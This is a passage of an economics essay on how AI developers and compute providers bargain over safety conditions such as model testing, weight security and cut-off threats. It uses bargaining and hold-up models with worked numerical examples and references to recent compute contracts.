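Suppose the price is fixed at 72.5 and the companies must either accept the testing condition in full or reject it. Testing would cut the developer's gain from 7.5 to 1.5 and raise the provider's from 7.5 to 17.5. The product of the gains would fall from 56.25 to 26.25, so with equal bargaining weights they leave testing out, even though it would increase the joint surplus. If the provider's weight is 0.8, testing raises the weighted product from 7.5 to about 10.7, so they include it. They include testing whenever the provider's weight is above about 0.66.

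If the companies can apply the condition to only some of the developer's models, and its costs and benefits are proportional to the share of models covered, the same formula gives a share of 25% at equal weights and 85% at a weight of 0.8.

Once a contract is signed, the developer can refuse a new condition and keep the 27.5 it already has, so the provider's bargaining weight doesn't help it add the condition unless the provider has some other threat.

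Companies that can't change the price can still trade one clause for another. A provider might accept a longer notice period before a cut-off in return for outside testing. Such barter is clumsy, as an example from Nash shows. Bill and Jack each own a few goods and have no money. In Nash's solution, Bill gets Jack's pen, toy and knife, and Jack gets Bill's book, whip, ball and bat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, but Bill gives it up because he has no money to offer instead. With money, he would keep the ball and pay Jack, and each of them could gain 9. A compute contract negotiated at a fixed price could likewise contain conditions that burden one side more than they benefit the other.

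### When neither side knows what the condition is worth

The worked example assumes both companies know that testing costs 6 and is worth 10. In practice, the developer knows its costs better than the provider does, and only the provider knows how much it fears a scandal.

Suppose the provider states how much it values testing and the developer states what testing would cost. If the stated value is higher than the stated cost, they include testing and lower the price by the midpoint of the two. The provider's true value is 10, and the developer honestly states its cost, which is equally likely to be 2 or 6. If the provider is also honest, it gives a discount of 6 or 8 and gains 4 or 2, for an average of 3. If it instead claims a value of 4, it gives a discount of 3 and gains 7 when the cost is 2, but gets no testing and gains nothing when the cost is 6. Its average gain is then 3.5, so it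 does better by lying. Half the time, though, the lie prevents an agreement on testing that would have left the two companies jointly better off by 4.

A cleverer procedure might solve this small example, but Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that none can solve the problem in general. Their model has a buyer and a seller of one object, each of whom knows only their own valuation, and the two valuations are independent. The developer here is in effect selling its consent to testing. If both sides are free to refuse and each has reason to report its valuation honestly, no procedure can guarantee that they trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless an outsider subsidises the deal.

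*The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) considers a price set in advance that either side may refuse. If the seller's median cost is lower than the buyer's median value, the two sides lose at most half of the gains they could have made with full information. A standard discount for developers that accept outside testing would work this way. It would miss some worthwhile deals but leave the companies little to argue about.

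If the provider sells competing models, part of the 10 may come from delaying a rival's product, which makes the true figure even harder for the developer to guess.

### When a condition affects later negotiations

Testing might teach the provider a lot about the developer's plans. Suppose this would raise the provider's weight from 0.5 to 0.8 when the two renew the contract. Under an otherwise identical deal, the developer would then get 4.5 a month less and the provider 4.5 a month more.

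The shift alone need not prevent agreement. One company loses what the other gains, so the provider could compensate the developer with a larger discount today. But the provider needs enough cash for that discount, and the developer has to foresee how large a discount it will need. The developer may prefer to protect itself, for example by spending 5 a month to keep its software working on another provider's chips. That spending is a loss to the two companies combined. It brings the cost of testing to 11 against a benefit of 10, so they don't agree to the condition.

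Precedent can have the same effect. A developer that accepts testing from one provider may face the same demand from its other providers. If that costs the developer another 5, its total cost is again 11. The other providers would benefit, but they aren't part of the negotiation and contribute nothing to the discount.

Renewal talks have a further difficulty because the two companies are already doing business. During a dispute, the provider can be slow to fix faults and the developer can move work elsewhere, so each company's earnings depend on how both behave. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, added this feature to a model in which players take turns making offers. They found that sufficiently patient players may delay agreement, and may end up with a worse outcome than necessary, even when they are fully rational and have complete information. A condition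 that benefits both companies could arrive late for this reason.

### When the harm falls on outsiders

Each company counts only its own costs and benefits. Suppose again that testing costs the developer 6 and is worth only 4 to the provider, but also prevents an average of 50 a month in harm to hospitals, banks and members of the public. The total benefit is 54, but the companies still leave testing out of the deal because neither receives the 50.

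Giving the provider more bargaining power wouldn't change this. A provider with a weight of 0.8 would also leave the condition out. The companies would agree to testing if either one were responsible for a small part of the harm. If the provider had to pay 3 of the 50, testing would be worth 7 to it. If the developer had to pay the 3 instead, its net cost of testing would fall to 3, below the 4 that testing is worth to the provider.

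This exception is probably the most important one for AI safety. Protecting model weights from theft directly benefits the developer, because they are its most valuable property, but much of the benefit of testing for dangerous abilities goes to people outside the contract. The models therefore predict that compute contracts will contain more about security than about testing. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI fits this prediction, although one contract is thin evidence.

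### Safety spending before the bargain

So far the companies have negotiated the condition and the price together. If one side has to pay for a safety measure before the companies agree on a price, that side's bargaining weight matters more.

Two papers study this kind of bargaining between AI companies, though neither concerns the supply of compute. In *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023), the maker of a general model and a specialist that adapts it first agree on how to share the revenue, then decide how much to invest. Each company's share gives it a reason to invest, so even a very powerful model maker may do best by leaving the specialist a share. In this setting, a change in bargaining power can affect the total revenue as well as each company's share.

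*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reverses the order and deals directly with safety. The companies are a model maker and several competing businesses that use its model, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. The model maker first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then negotiates a fee with each business, using the weighted Nash formula and taking the other fees as given. The businesses may pay for further safety training of their own before they compete for customers.

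In the main version, only the businesses suffer when the chatbot gives bad advice. The model maker still has a reason to spend on safety, because it can charge a higher fee for a safer model. But it pays the whole cost and recovers only part of the benefit, so it may spend less than would maximise the industry's total profits, even though the businesses would together be willing to pay for more. Giving the model maker more bargaining weight never reduces total safety investment in the model and can increase it.

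The effect can be large. Suppose the businesses pay a flat subscription, do some safety training themselves, and get value from the model maker's safety data that grows with the square root of its quantity. Under Tsoy's formulas, the model maker then invests about 25% of the best level when its weight is 0.5, and about 64% when its weight is 0.8. It invests less if it charges by the amount of text processed.

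The businesses, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because a safer chatbot helps each of them win customers from the others. A legal minimum for safety raises investment in the model, but a very strict one could make the business unprofitable and drive the model maker out. Tsoy's analysis covers fairly minor accidents and not catastrophic risks, so it is of little use for judging the harms that worry governments most.

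The point about timing may carry over to data centres. Suppose a provider could build better protection for model weights at a cost of 6 a month, and a developer would value it at 10. If they negotiate before the provider builds, they agree to the protection whatever their bargaining weights. If the provider has to build first, the cost is sunk by the time they discuss the price, and the provider recovers only its share of the 10. A provider with a bargaining weight of 0.8 would get back 8 and so would build, but one with a weight of 0.5 would get back only 5 and so wouldn't.

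## What changes when only one side depends on the other?

A company that its partner cannot do without may be able to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer instead of haggling. In the running example, where a cluster worth $100 million a month to a developer costs a provider $40 million to supply, evenly matched companies settle on a price of $72.5 million. The developer gets $27.5 million, compared with $20 million without a deal, and the provider gets $32.5 million, compared with $25 million.

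### Take it or leave it

Suppose the provider charges a fixed list price of 72.5 and adds a testing condition to its standard terms. The developer gains 7.5 from the deal, so it will accept any condition that costs it less than that. The contract will therefore include testing that costs the developer 6 a month and is worth only 1 to the provider, although the two companies together lose 5 a month from it.

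If the developer makes the final offer at the same price, it can remove the condition, even if the condition is worth 10 to the provider. The provider objects but signs, because it still prefers 32.5 to the 25 it would get from its alternative.

| Who makes the final offer | Value of testing to the provider | Result | Developer gets | Provider gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 1 | Testing included | 21.5 | 33.5 |
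| Provider | 10 | Testing included | 21.5 | 42.5 |
| Developer | 1 | No testing | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| Developer | 10 | No testing | 27.5 | 32.5 |

These results depend on the fixed price as much as on power. A provider that could also dictate the price would charge 80 without testing, leaving the developer with its 20. To add testing, the provider would have to lower the price to 74, which it would do only if testing were worth more than 6 to it. A developer that dictated the price would pay 65 without testing. If testing were worth 10 to the provider, the developer would accept it in return for a price of 55.

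A fixed price and a dominant provider can together benefit people outside the contract. Companies that can adjust the price often leave out testing that mainly benefits the public. But if the list price is fixed, a dominant provider needs only a slight preference for testing to impose it.

A list price applies to many customers, though, and some of them have better alternatives. Suppose ten developers rent identical clusters at 72.5. Eight of them gain 7.5 from the deal and two gain only 3. A condition that costs each developer 6 makes those two leave, and the provider loses 7.5 a month on each. The provider gains overall only if the condition is worth more than about 1.9 a month to it for each of the eight that stay.

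### Dependence that begins after signing

Two companies can start out evenly matched and become unequal once one of them has invested in the relationship. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates this with a printing press that its owner installs for a publisher at a rent of $5,500 a day. The owner just breaks even, because the press costs $1,500 a day to run and $4,000 a day to pay for. Once the press is in place, the best offer from another publisher nearby is $3,500 a day. The first publisher can then claim hard times and push the rent down close to $3,500. The owner would never have bought the press at that rent but will probably accept it, because the money for the press is already spent.

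This is hold-up, the use of the other side's sunk investment to force worse terms on it. The press owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper that can't quickly find another press will lose a lot if it misses a few days, so the press owner can claim breakdowns or high maintenance costs and ask for more money. Klein and colleagues point out that such claims are hard to disprove in court. They suggest that this risk is why newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers, who plan further ahead, generally don't. Like a newspaper, a developer serving millions of users is hurt immediately by an interruption, while a research project can more easily wait.

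Oliver Williamson, another of the economists who developed the theory, described such behaviour as opportunism, or "self-interest seeking with guile". *Asset specificity and holdups* (Klein, 2009) finds this definition misleading because a hold-up requires no deceit, only a change that the contract doesn't cover and a reputation too weak to stop one side from exploiting it. An earlier paper, *Why Hold-Ups Occur* (Klein, 1996), attributes hold-ups to market changes large enough that the parties' contract and their concern for future business no longer keep them to the deal. A provider could sign a compute contract in good faith and no longer want to honour it two years later, after the market price has doubled.

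In the example, suppose the developer rewrites its software for the provider's chips. Its older cluster uses different chips and now runs the software badly, so in a dispute the developer would earn 5 a month from it instead of 20. When the two sides next negotiate the price, their disagreement payoffs total 30, and a deal adds another 30. With equal bargaining weights, the Nash formula gives the developer 20 and the provider 40, at a price of 80, so the developer pays 7.5 a month more than before for the same machines.

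If the price instead stays at 72.5 and the provider dictates the conditions, the developer has 22.5 to lose, so the provider can impose conditions three times as costly as before.

### Who decides what the contract leaves out

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) is mainly about the effect on earlier investment. No contract can list every future decision, so the owner of an asset keeps all the rights over it that the contract doesn't give away. Grossman and Hart call these residual rights of control. If a publisher's contract with a printer doesn't mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one. The two may well agree to print more copies, since both can gain, but the owner will charge for its consent.

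A three-year contract for data-centre compute may not cover a type of model that nobody had thought of when the companies signed it. If the provider owns the machines and the contract doesn't let the developer use them as it likes, the provider can ask for new safety conditions, or for money, before it lets the work go ahead.

Because each side can foresee this, it invests less in the relationship. Suppose rewriting the software would raise the value of the cluster from 100 to 110, at no cost. In the next negotiation, the developer would get 25, down from 27.5, and the provider would get 45. The developer therefore leaves the software alone, although the two companies together would have gained 10 a month. It would rewrite the software only if doing so added more than 15. Klein and colleagues likewise expect companies to make fewer specialised investments and to pay for standby facilities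 they would not otherwise need.

One company can buy the other to get the residual rights, but Grossman and Hart stress that the acquired company's managers then lose control over their assets, and with it some of their reason to invest. Anthropic's plan to lease its own chips is a smaller step toward the same kind of control.

A long contract at a fixed price is the more usual protection, but it can go wrong, as the best-known case shows. In 1919 Fisher Body, a maker of car bodies, expanded its factories to supply General Motors. General Motors promised to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, so that it couldn't threaten to go elsewhere once the factories existed. To protect General Motors, the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6% and sent price disputes to arbitration. Demand for closed cars then rose sharply. By Klein's account, General Motors asked in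 1922 for new plants next to its own, which the contract didn't cover, and Fisher resisted until General Motors agreed to pay half the additional investment. The price formula stayed the same, so Fisher's profits rose. General Motors bought the rest of the company in 1926.

Historians and economists dispute the facts. Klein and colleagues originally wrote that Fisher refused to build near General Motors, but Klein later accepted Ronald Coase's evidence that all of Fisher's new plants from 1922 to 1924 were next to General Motors' plants. In Klein's revised version, Fisher held up General Motors by threatening not to build unless it got better terms. Freeland's *Creating Holdup Through Vertical Integration* uses primary historical evidence, and its title reverses the usual story that the merger was a cure. The case is a poor basis for estimating how often hold-up happens, but it does illustrate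 how a promise that protects one company's investment can prevent the other from leaving. The take-or-pay promises that developers make to providers can have the same effect.

### The pretext problem

A safety condition can give the provider an opportunity to reopen the price. The risk is greatest when the wording is vague.

> *This clause is invented.* The Developer shall maintain safety practices that the Provider considers adequate. If it does not, the Provider may withdraw the Cluster.

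In the earlier deal where testing is worth 10 to the provider, the price is 64.5 and the developer gets 29.5, 2 more than it would get without testing. The developer then adapts its software, and its disagreement payoff falls to 5. The provider declares the testing inadequate but offers to continue if they renegotiate the price. The new price is 72, which leaves the developer with 22.

A developer that expects this may reject the clause even if it doesn't object to testing. Suppose the provider couldn't reopen the price without the clause. At a price of 64.5, the developer is better off without the clause if it puts the chance of such a dispute above about 27%. An honest provider could offer a larger discount, but at a price below 62.5 the provider would also be better off without testing. If the developer puts the chance above about 42%, no price satisfies both companies. Because the provider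 can't prove that it is honest, they lose a condition that would have benefited them both. The fear that SpaceX could reprice Anthropic's capacity is of this kind.

Coase thought that concern for future business usually prevents opportunism, and the example offers some support. At 64.5, with testing, each similar customer earns the provider 9.5 a month more than renting the machines by the day would, so losing one would cost more than the 7.5 the provider gains by repricing. But reputation deters the provider only if other customers recognise the hold-up, and they may not be able to if the clause is vague and the provider says it acted for safety.

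Slow service is even harder to interpret than an open dispute. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a company that sells access to its AI models while competing with the applications its customers build on them. Such a company may offer good service at first and worse service once switching becomes expensive. In the model, it lowers quality until customers are indifferent between staying and leaving. If a customer could earn 20 elsewhere but switching cost 15, the company could push the customer's earnings down to 5.

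Besanson discusses a possible real example. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, developers complained that the previous version had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson treats the complaints as a hypothesis to test, because a capacity shortage or a change in workloads could look the same from outside. A developer whose provider throttles its cluster "for safety reasons" would face similar uncertainty.

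The paper also proposes three requirements to distinguish genuine safety restrictions from commercial ones. The company should publish its reasons before enforcing the restriction, and give access to everyone with a comparable legitimate need, including competitors. It should also publish the technical conditions for lifting the restriction and review them periodically. Besanson wrote these requirements for restrictions on access to powerful models, but they adapt fairly easily to compute. A provider could announce its testing standard in advance, apply it to its own AI laboratory, and state what a developer must do to regain access to a suspended cluster. This would make it harder to use safety as a pretext, though a provider could still design a standard that its own laboratory easily meets.

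The parties can also remove the provider's incentive for falsely claiming a breach. Their contract could keep the price fixed during any safety dispute, require the provider to refund fees for a suspended cluster, and bar it from renting the machines to anyone else until an outside evaluator has ruled. A developer should be more willing to accept a demanding safety condition with these limits than a mild one without them.

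### A small developer on standard terms

Suppose a start-up rents $1 million of compute a month, one hundredth of the amount in the example, all from one large cloud company on its published terms. Ending the arrangement could close the start-up but would barely affect the cloud company.

The pretext problem matters less here because AWS can end its standard agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice. It doesn't need to invent a safety breach to drop a customer or force it to accept a higher price, so a vague safety clause adds little risk for the start-up. The clause is a greater risk to a developer with a firm multi-year contract, because an alleged breach could give the provider a way to end or renegotiate it.

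The start-up's weakness doesn't mean it will face demanding safety conditions either. If its gain from the deal is also one hundredth of the earlier figure, or $75,000 a month, an outside evaluation that cost every customer $100,000 a month would drive it away. The provider would also have to pay staff to check thousands of such customers. A short list of forbidden uses like AWS's makes more sense, because it costs most customers almost nothing to obey.

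*Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) applies Williamson's ideas to specialised AI companies that reach their customers through another firm's general-purpose AI agent. The stronger firm can make the relationship less valuable without changing the agreed price, for instance by sending more work to a competing tool. The paper advises the weaker company to negotiate minimum terms, notice of technical changes, audit rights and help with moving out when the contract ends. A start-up on standard terms usually can't get these, so the paper's other advice, to invest mainly in things that keep their value with any partner, is more useful to it.

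They also describe compute as a generic resource that anyone can rent. That is a fair objection to assuming that every small customer is locked in to its provider. A start-up that uses common Nvidia chips and ordinary software may be able to switch providers within weeks if another has capacity. It becomes dependent when it builds around one cloud's own chips, databases and tools.

### A data-centre company with one dominant tenant

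Suppose a provider borrows money to build a data centre for a single developer and fills it with chips that few other customers can use. The provider's disagreement payoff falls from 25 to 10, while the developer's stays at 20. When they next negotiate, the price falls to 65, which gives the developer 35 and the provider 25. If the price is instead fixed at 72.5, the developer can demand conditions that cost the provider up to 22.5.

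If only the provider depends on the developer, the developer might use its bargaining power to require better protection of its model weights, which could make the model harder to steal. It might also remove the provider's right to inspect its work or suspend its service from the contract, and this could make the developer harder to restrain.

A take-or-pay contract should protect the data-centre company for its full term, but enforcing it takes time. Klein and colleagues cite the manufacturer Westinghouse, which cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later, the courts had not decided the lawsuits, and the customers that had settled had accepted much less than their contracts promised. A data-centre company with monthly loan payments might run out of money before a court rules, so it may accept a lower price even when it would win the case.

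Vague security duties are risky for this company because a tenant could use them as a pretext to leave. If the market price of compute falls, a tenant that has promised to pay 72.5 has a reason to claim that its landlord's security is inadequate. A clause that lets the tenant leave over any serious security failing could then let it escape the take-or-pay promise. The company, and especially its lenders, would want the contract to list the required locks, encryption and staff checks precisely.

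### What a higher price does to safety spending

A higher compute price moves money from the developer to the provider, but it may also change how much compute the developer devotes to safety, even if the contract contains no safety condition. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI: Compute Pricing and the Safety Tax* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this possibility.

In their model, several developers race to build a new AI system. Each buys compute at a price per unit and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race. More safety lowers the chance of a disaster, which would cost every developer something and leave nobody with the prize. For each developer,

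performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The exponent θ describes how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. "Safety" means the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance.

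Jensen and colleagues find that when the developers are identical, a higher compute price makes a disaster less likely if and only if

θ > α / β

Suppose a higher price leads each developer to buy half as much compute for both safety and capability. Less safety work lowers the odds of avoiding disaster, but a less capable system needs less safety work. When α and β are both 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. If θ is 1.5, halving the compute raises one developer's odds of avoiding disaster from 9 to about 10.7, which raises its chance from 90% to about 91%. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall to about 7.6 and the chance to about 88%. In the full model, developers may also change how they divide their compute, but the same threshold applies.

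Nobody has a reliable value for θ. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which some measures of safety improved with compute much as performance did, but those experiments studied language models from 2021 and 2022, not disasters. The theory therefore gives a provider no general reason to believe that raising or lowering its prices will make its customers safer.

The model also treats compute as the only input, so developers can't respond to a higher price by hiring more safety researchers. Developers can't enter or leave the race either, although in reality a large price increase might well drive out a small company. Jensen and colleagues could not prove most of their claims mathematically. They tested these claims by computer on many sets of values and describe them as robust observations about the model.

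Hold-up fits the model imperfectly for two further reasons. First, the model uses a price per unit, whereas the developer in the running example rents a whole cluster. Raising its rent from 72.5 to 80 gives it no reason to use fewer of the machines it has already rented, although it may have less cash for outside testing. Second, hold-up raises the price for one developer but not for its rivals, while the condition above covers a price that all of them pay.

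Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount on compute for one developer can make a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can hardly compete and it can concentrate on safety. This result depends on the assumption that developers care about winning and gain nothing from better performance in itself. A small discount can make a disaster more likely, even if it goes to the more safety-conscious developer, because the competitor may neglect safety to keep up.

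Jensen and colleagues suggest that future research study discounts in return for a commitment to a certain level of safety. The testing deal at a price of 64.5 is a simple version of such a discount. A general price cut leaves the developer free to spend the savings on performance, but under this deal the developer gets the discount only if it agrees to the testing.

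## Is a threat to cut off compute believable?

A provider that gives a developer a discount for testing its models still needs a way to make sure the developer does the testing. The obvious way is to threaten to cut off the developer's compute. This threat is easy to write into a contract, but carrying it out could cost the provider a lot of money, and a developer that knows this may ignore the threat.

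### The cut-off game

Suppose a developer rents a very large cluster, on which the provider earns a margin (fees minus running costs) of $0.5 billion a month. Events happen in this order:

1. The two companies sign a contract that requires testing before each release.
2. The developer either tests its new model or releases it untested. Skipping the tests gains it $2 billion, because it reaches the market before a rival.
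3. If the developer has skipped the tests, the provider either cuts it off or carries on. Losing the cluster would cost the developer $6 billion.

Economists solve such a game backwards, because the developer's best choice depends on what it expects the provider to do. The provider thinks the untested model has a 1% chance of causing it a loss of $100 billion, for instance through lawsuits. It can avoid that expected loss of $1 billion by cutting the developer off. But if it would then need four months to re-let the machines, it would lose $2 billion in rent, so it keeps supplying compute. The developer can work this out in advance, so it doesn't believe the threat and skips the tests.

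If the provider can re-let the machines in one month, cutting off the developer costs only $0.5 billion. The threat is now credible. The developer would gain $2 billion and lose $6 billion, so it does the testing and the provider never has to act. The general rule is that the provider cuts off the developer only if

chance of loss × size of loss > monthly margin × months to re-let

With these numbers, the threat is believable if the provider can re-let the compute in less than two months. The table shows, in billions of dollars, how other facts about the provider and the contract can change this.

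| Situation | Cost of cutting off | Loss avoided | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months to re-let | 2.0 | 1.0 | empty |
| One month to re-let | 0.5 | 1.0 | credible |
| One month, but the provider is worth only $30 billion | 0.5 | 0.3 | empty |
| One month, but the provider owns 10% of the developer | 1.1 | 1.0 | empty |
| One month, but a 20% risk of having to pay the developer's losses | 1.7 | 1.0 | empty |

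A company can't lose more than it is worth, so a small provider with large debts has less reason to fear a catastrophe than Google does. A provider that owns shares in the developer bears part of the damage it causes by cutting off compute. According to CNA, Google, Amazon and Microsoft are all investors in Anthropic, which should make them more reluctant to cut it off, whether or not they have a good reason.

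The last row describes a provider that isn't sure it could prove the breach. If an arbitrator found no breach, the provider would owe the developer $6 billion. It might also lose the rest of the contract, because a wrongful cut-off could let the developer leave, as Anthropic can if Microsoft breaches their agreement.

### Scarce compute

A shortage of compute, like the present one, makes the threat more credible because the provider can find another tenant sooner. It also gives the provider more reason to abuse its right to cut off compute. Suppose the contract has 24 months to run and a new tenant would pay $0.2 billion a month more. By evicting the developer, the provider would gain $4.8 billion in higher rent and lose $0.5 billion while it re-let the machines, for a net gain of $4.3 billion, even if the developer had run every required test. A developer that expects to lose the cluster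 either way has no reason to test, so the threat works only if the developer also believes that testing will let it keep the cluster.

### Paying for a waiver

Even a credible threat may not lead to a cut-off, because the two companies can renegotiate after a breach. If the provider takes one month to re-let the cluster, it loses $0.5 billion by cutting off the developer and expects to lose $1 billion by doing nothing. It is therefore better off waiving the breach for any payment above $0.5 billion, and the developer would pay up to $6 billion to keep the cluster.

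With equal bargaining weights, the Nash formula puts the payment for a waiver at $3.25 billion. The developer gains only $2 billion by skipping the tests, so it still does them. But if the provider's weight is only 0.2, the payment falls to $1.6 billion, and the developer releases the untested model, pays for the waiver and keeps $0.4 billion. Breaking the condition is profitable for the developer whenever the provider's weight is below about 0.27. Bargaining power had little effect on whether the companies agreed on testing when they could adjust the price, but it can determine whether the developer then carries out the tests.

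The provider may not mind, because a payment of $1.6 billion exceeds its expected loss and leaves it better off than if the developer had obeyed. The public gets none of this money and still bears the risk from the untested model.

If the threat is not believable, the provider may even end up paying the developer that broke the contract. Suppose withdrawing and testing the model would cost the developer $0.7 billion. The provider would gain by paying the developer anything up to $1 billion to do so, even though it has already given the developer a discount for the same testing.

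### Making the threat more believable

A smaller sanction costs the provider less, so it can be believable even though a threat of full cut-off would not be here. If re-letting took four months, withdrawing a fifth of the machines would cost the provider at most $0.4 billion and the developer perhaps $1.2 billion, which is enough to make the developer spend $0.7 billion on the overdue tests. SpaceX's contract to supply Google has a similar graded remedy, although it covers late delivery and protects the customer. Cape Fear Advisors reports in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that if SpaceX missed a September 2026 delivery date, Google could terminate the contract or take fewer chips at a lower fee.

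Partial sanctions are weak because the developer chooses which work to stop. It could keep the untested model running and cut research instead. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that safety research competes with model development for compute at Anthropic. Throttling a developer might therefore reduce its safety work.

A contract could end supply automatically whenever the developer released a model without a test certificate, so the provider would not have to decide whether to accept the loss. But the two companies could agree to amend the contract and restore supply the next day, at a price. An automatic trigger can also cut off supply by mistake, for example because a document was lost. If the trigger depends on incidents that the developer reports, the developer has a reason to stop reporting them.

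Companies may prefer to keep open the option of ending a contract. In November 2026, the analyst Nick Patience noted that Anthropic can terminate a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, one of its smaller providers, because Lambda missed a lease deadline. Anthropic can use this option to leave or to ask for better terms.

Another device is a hostage, something valuable that one side will lose if it breaks its promise. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, distinguishes commitments, which are reciprocal acts that protect a relationship, from threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage. He argues that both appear mainly where someone has made a specialised investment that is hard to reverse. In the example, the developer could deposit $2.5 billion with an independent agent, which it would forfeit if it released an untested model. It would then do the testing even if it knew the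 provider would never cut it off.

Large developers can afford such a deposit. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Deciding who should receive a forfeited deposit is harder. A provider that stood to collect $2.5 billion would be tempted to invent a breach. If the money went to a charity instead, the provider would gain nothing by reporting a real breach, and the developer could buy the provider's silence cheaply, so the charity would need its own right to bring a claim.

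A neutral evaluator could decide whether a breach has occurred, which should reassure the developer. But the protections against false claims described in the previous section also weaken an honest provider's threat, because the provider must refund fees and cannot re-let the compute until the evaluator rules. If a ruling takes three months, suspension costs the provider $1.5 billion, more than the loss it avoids.

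The contract can avoid this by having the developer keep paying into a separate account during the suspension. The evaluator then awards the money to whichever side was right. A provider that is 80% sure of its case would then expect to lose only $0.3 billion. Somebody must still carry out the ruling. Watson, in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, writes that "at some level all enforcement is self-enforcement". The provider still controls the machines, and if only the two companies can enforce the ruling, they can also agree to ignore it.

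Protecting its reputation can give a provider reason to cut off a developer even when the dispute alone wouldn't justify it. Suppose four other developers have accepted the same condition and would all stop testing if they saw this developer go unpunished. If each breach carries an expected loss of $1 billion, overlooking the first costs the provider an expected $5 billion, which is enough to justify even the four-month cut-off. This works only if the other customers learn what happened. A provider like CoreWeave, with a few very large customers, has fewer others to deter and more to lose from each of them.

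### Promises that no court enforces

Companies also rely on informal promises, which economists call relational contracts. These can cover matters that both sides can see but neither could prove to a court, such as whether a developer tested a model carefully or just went through the motions. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, explain that such a promise has to be self-enforcing. Neither side should be able to gain more by breaking it than the future relationship is worth. If the relationship continues indefinitely and ends after a broken promise, the condition is

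one-time gain from breaking the promise ≤ monthly value of the relationship / monthly interest rate

The monthly value of the relationship is how much more a side earns with it than without it. Suppose that is $0.1 billion for the developer and the interest rate is 1% a month. The future relationship is then worth $10 billion today, so the developer wouldn't give it up to gain $2 billion by breaking a promise to run tests. If there is also a 10% chance each month that the relationship will end for some other reason, its value falls to about $0.8 billion and the developer breaks the promise. An informal promise therefore gives little assurance near the end of a contract that neither side expects to renew.

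Good alternatives weaken informal promises. Baker and colleagues show that a mediocre deal on the open market can make a better relational contract impossible, because either side can break its promise and take that deal instead. A provider in a tight market can easily find other customers, which makes its threat to cut off a developer more credible but its promise to treat the developer well less credible.

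*Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) adds that self-enforcement limits how large a reward one side can promise the other. A provider can't credibly offer a $12 billion bonus for excellent testing if the relationship is worth only $10 billion to it. Levin also finds that the best self-enforcing contract is often simple, with the same terms in every period. When one side can't observe the other's effort, two levels of pay are enough. For compute, that might mean a standard discount at each renewal, which the provider withholds if the testing was poor.

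Either side may also misjudge what the relationship is worth. Halac (2012) studies parties with incomplete information about this value, which seems realistic for compute, since a developer can't see how many other customers are waiting for the machines it uses. A developer that overestimates its importance to the provider may break a promise and lose its supply, even though both companies would have preferred to continue.

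### Developers that bind themselves

A developer might want a provider to be able to cut off its compute. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that bargainers can gain by giving up some of their freedom, because others then believe their commitments. By giving a provider the right to cut it off, a developer could convince customers or regulators that it would stop if a model proved dangerous.

A promise the developer makes alone is easier to withdraw. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy committing it to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical commentary on techtrenches.dev. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

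If Anthropic had written the commitment into a compute contract, it would have needed the provider's consent to remove it. Many providers would probably have agreed, because their business depends on selling compute. A provider that sold competing models might have refused, or eagerly enforced the pause, for reasons unrelated to safety. A body with no stake in either company's sales would be better suited to hold these rights, although it would still need the provider to switch off the machines.

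### The bills during a pause

Take-or-pay contracts can discourage a developer from pausing work because it must keep paying for idle machines. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.9 billion of compute, or about $1 billion a month, for training, research and other internal work in the first half of 2026. If all its contracts had been take-or-pay, Anthropic would have saved little by pausing that work.

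Anthropic would not have to leave the machines idle, though. It treats its compute as "a single, shared resource" and could use some of it to serve the customers it has been turning away. Pausing all internal work would have freed about two and a half times as much compute as Anthropic was using to serve paying customers, so the customers it turned away might not have needed all of it. But Anthropic could probably afford a short pause in training one model.

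A long pause would do a developer more harm. Anthropic says in its draft prospectus that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, The Indian Express reports. Withdrawing a model that customers already use would be worse still, because revenue would fall at once. Anthropic warns that its revenue depends largely on usage while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash and at greater risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

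In June, Anthropic had enough cash and short-term investments to cover nearly two years of commitments at the rate due in the year to September 2027, not counting salaries and other costs. It raised about $81.3 billion more by selling shares in November. Take-or-pay contracts therefore make pausing expensive for Anthropic but don't prevent it. A smaller developer with the same kind of contract could go bankrupt if it paused. Competition may be the greater obstacle for Anthropic, since thezvi interprets the filing to mean that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

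A contract could make pausing cheaper by delaying the payments.

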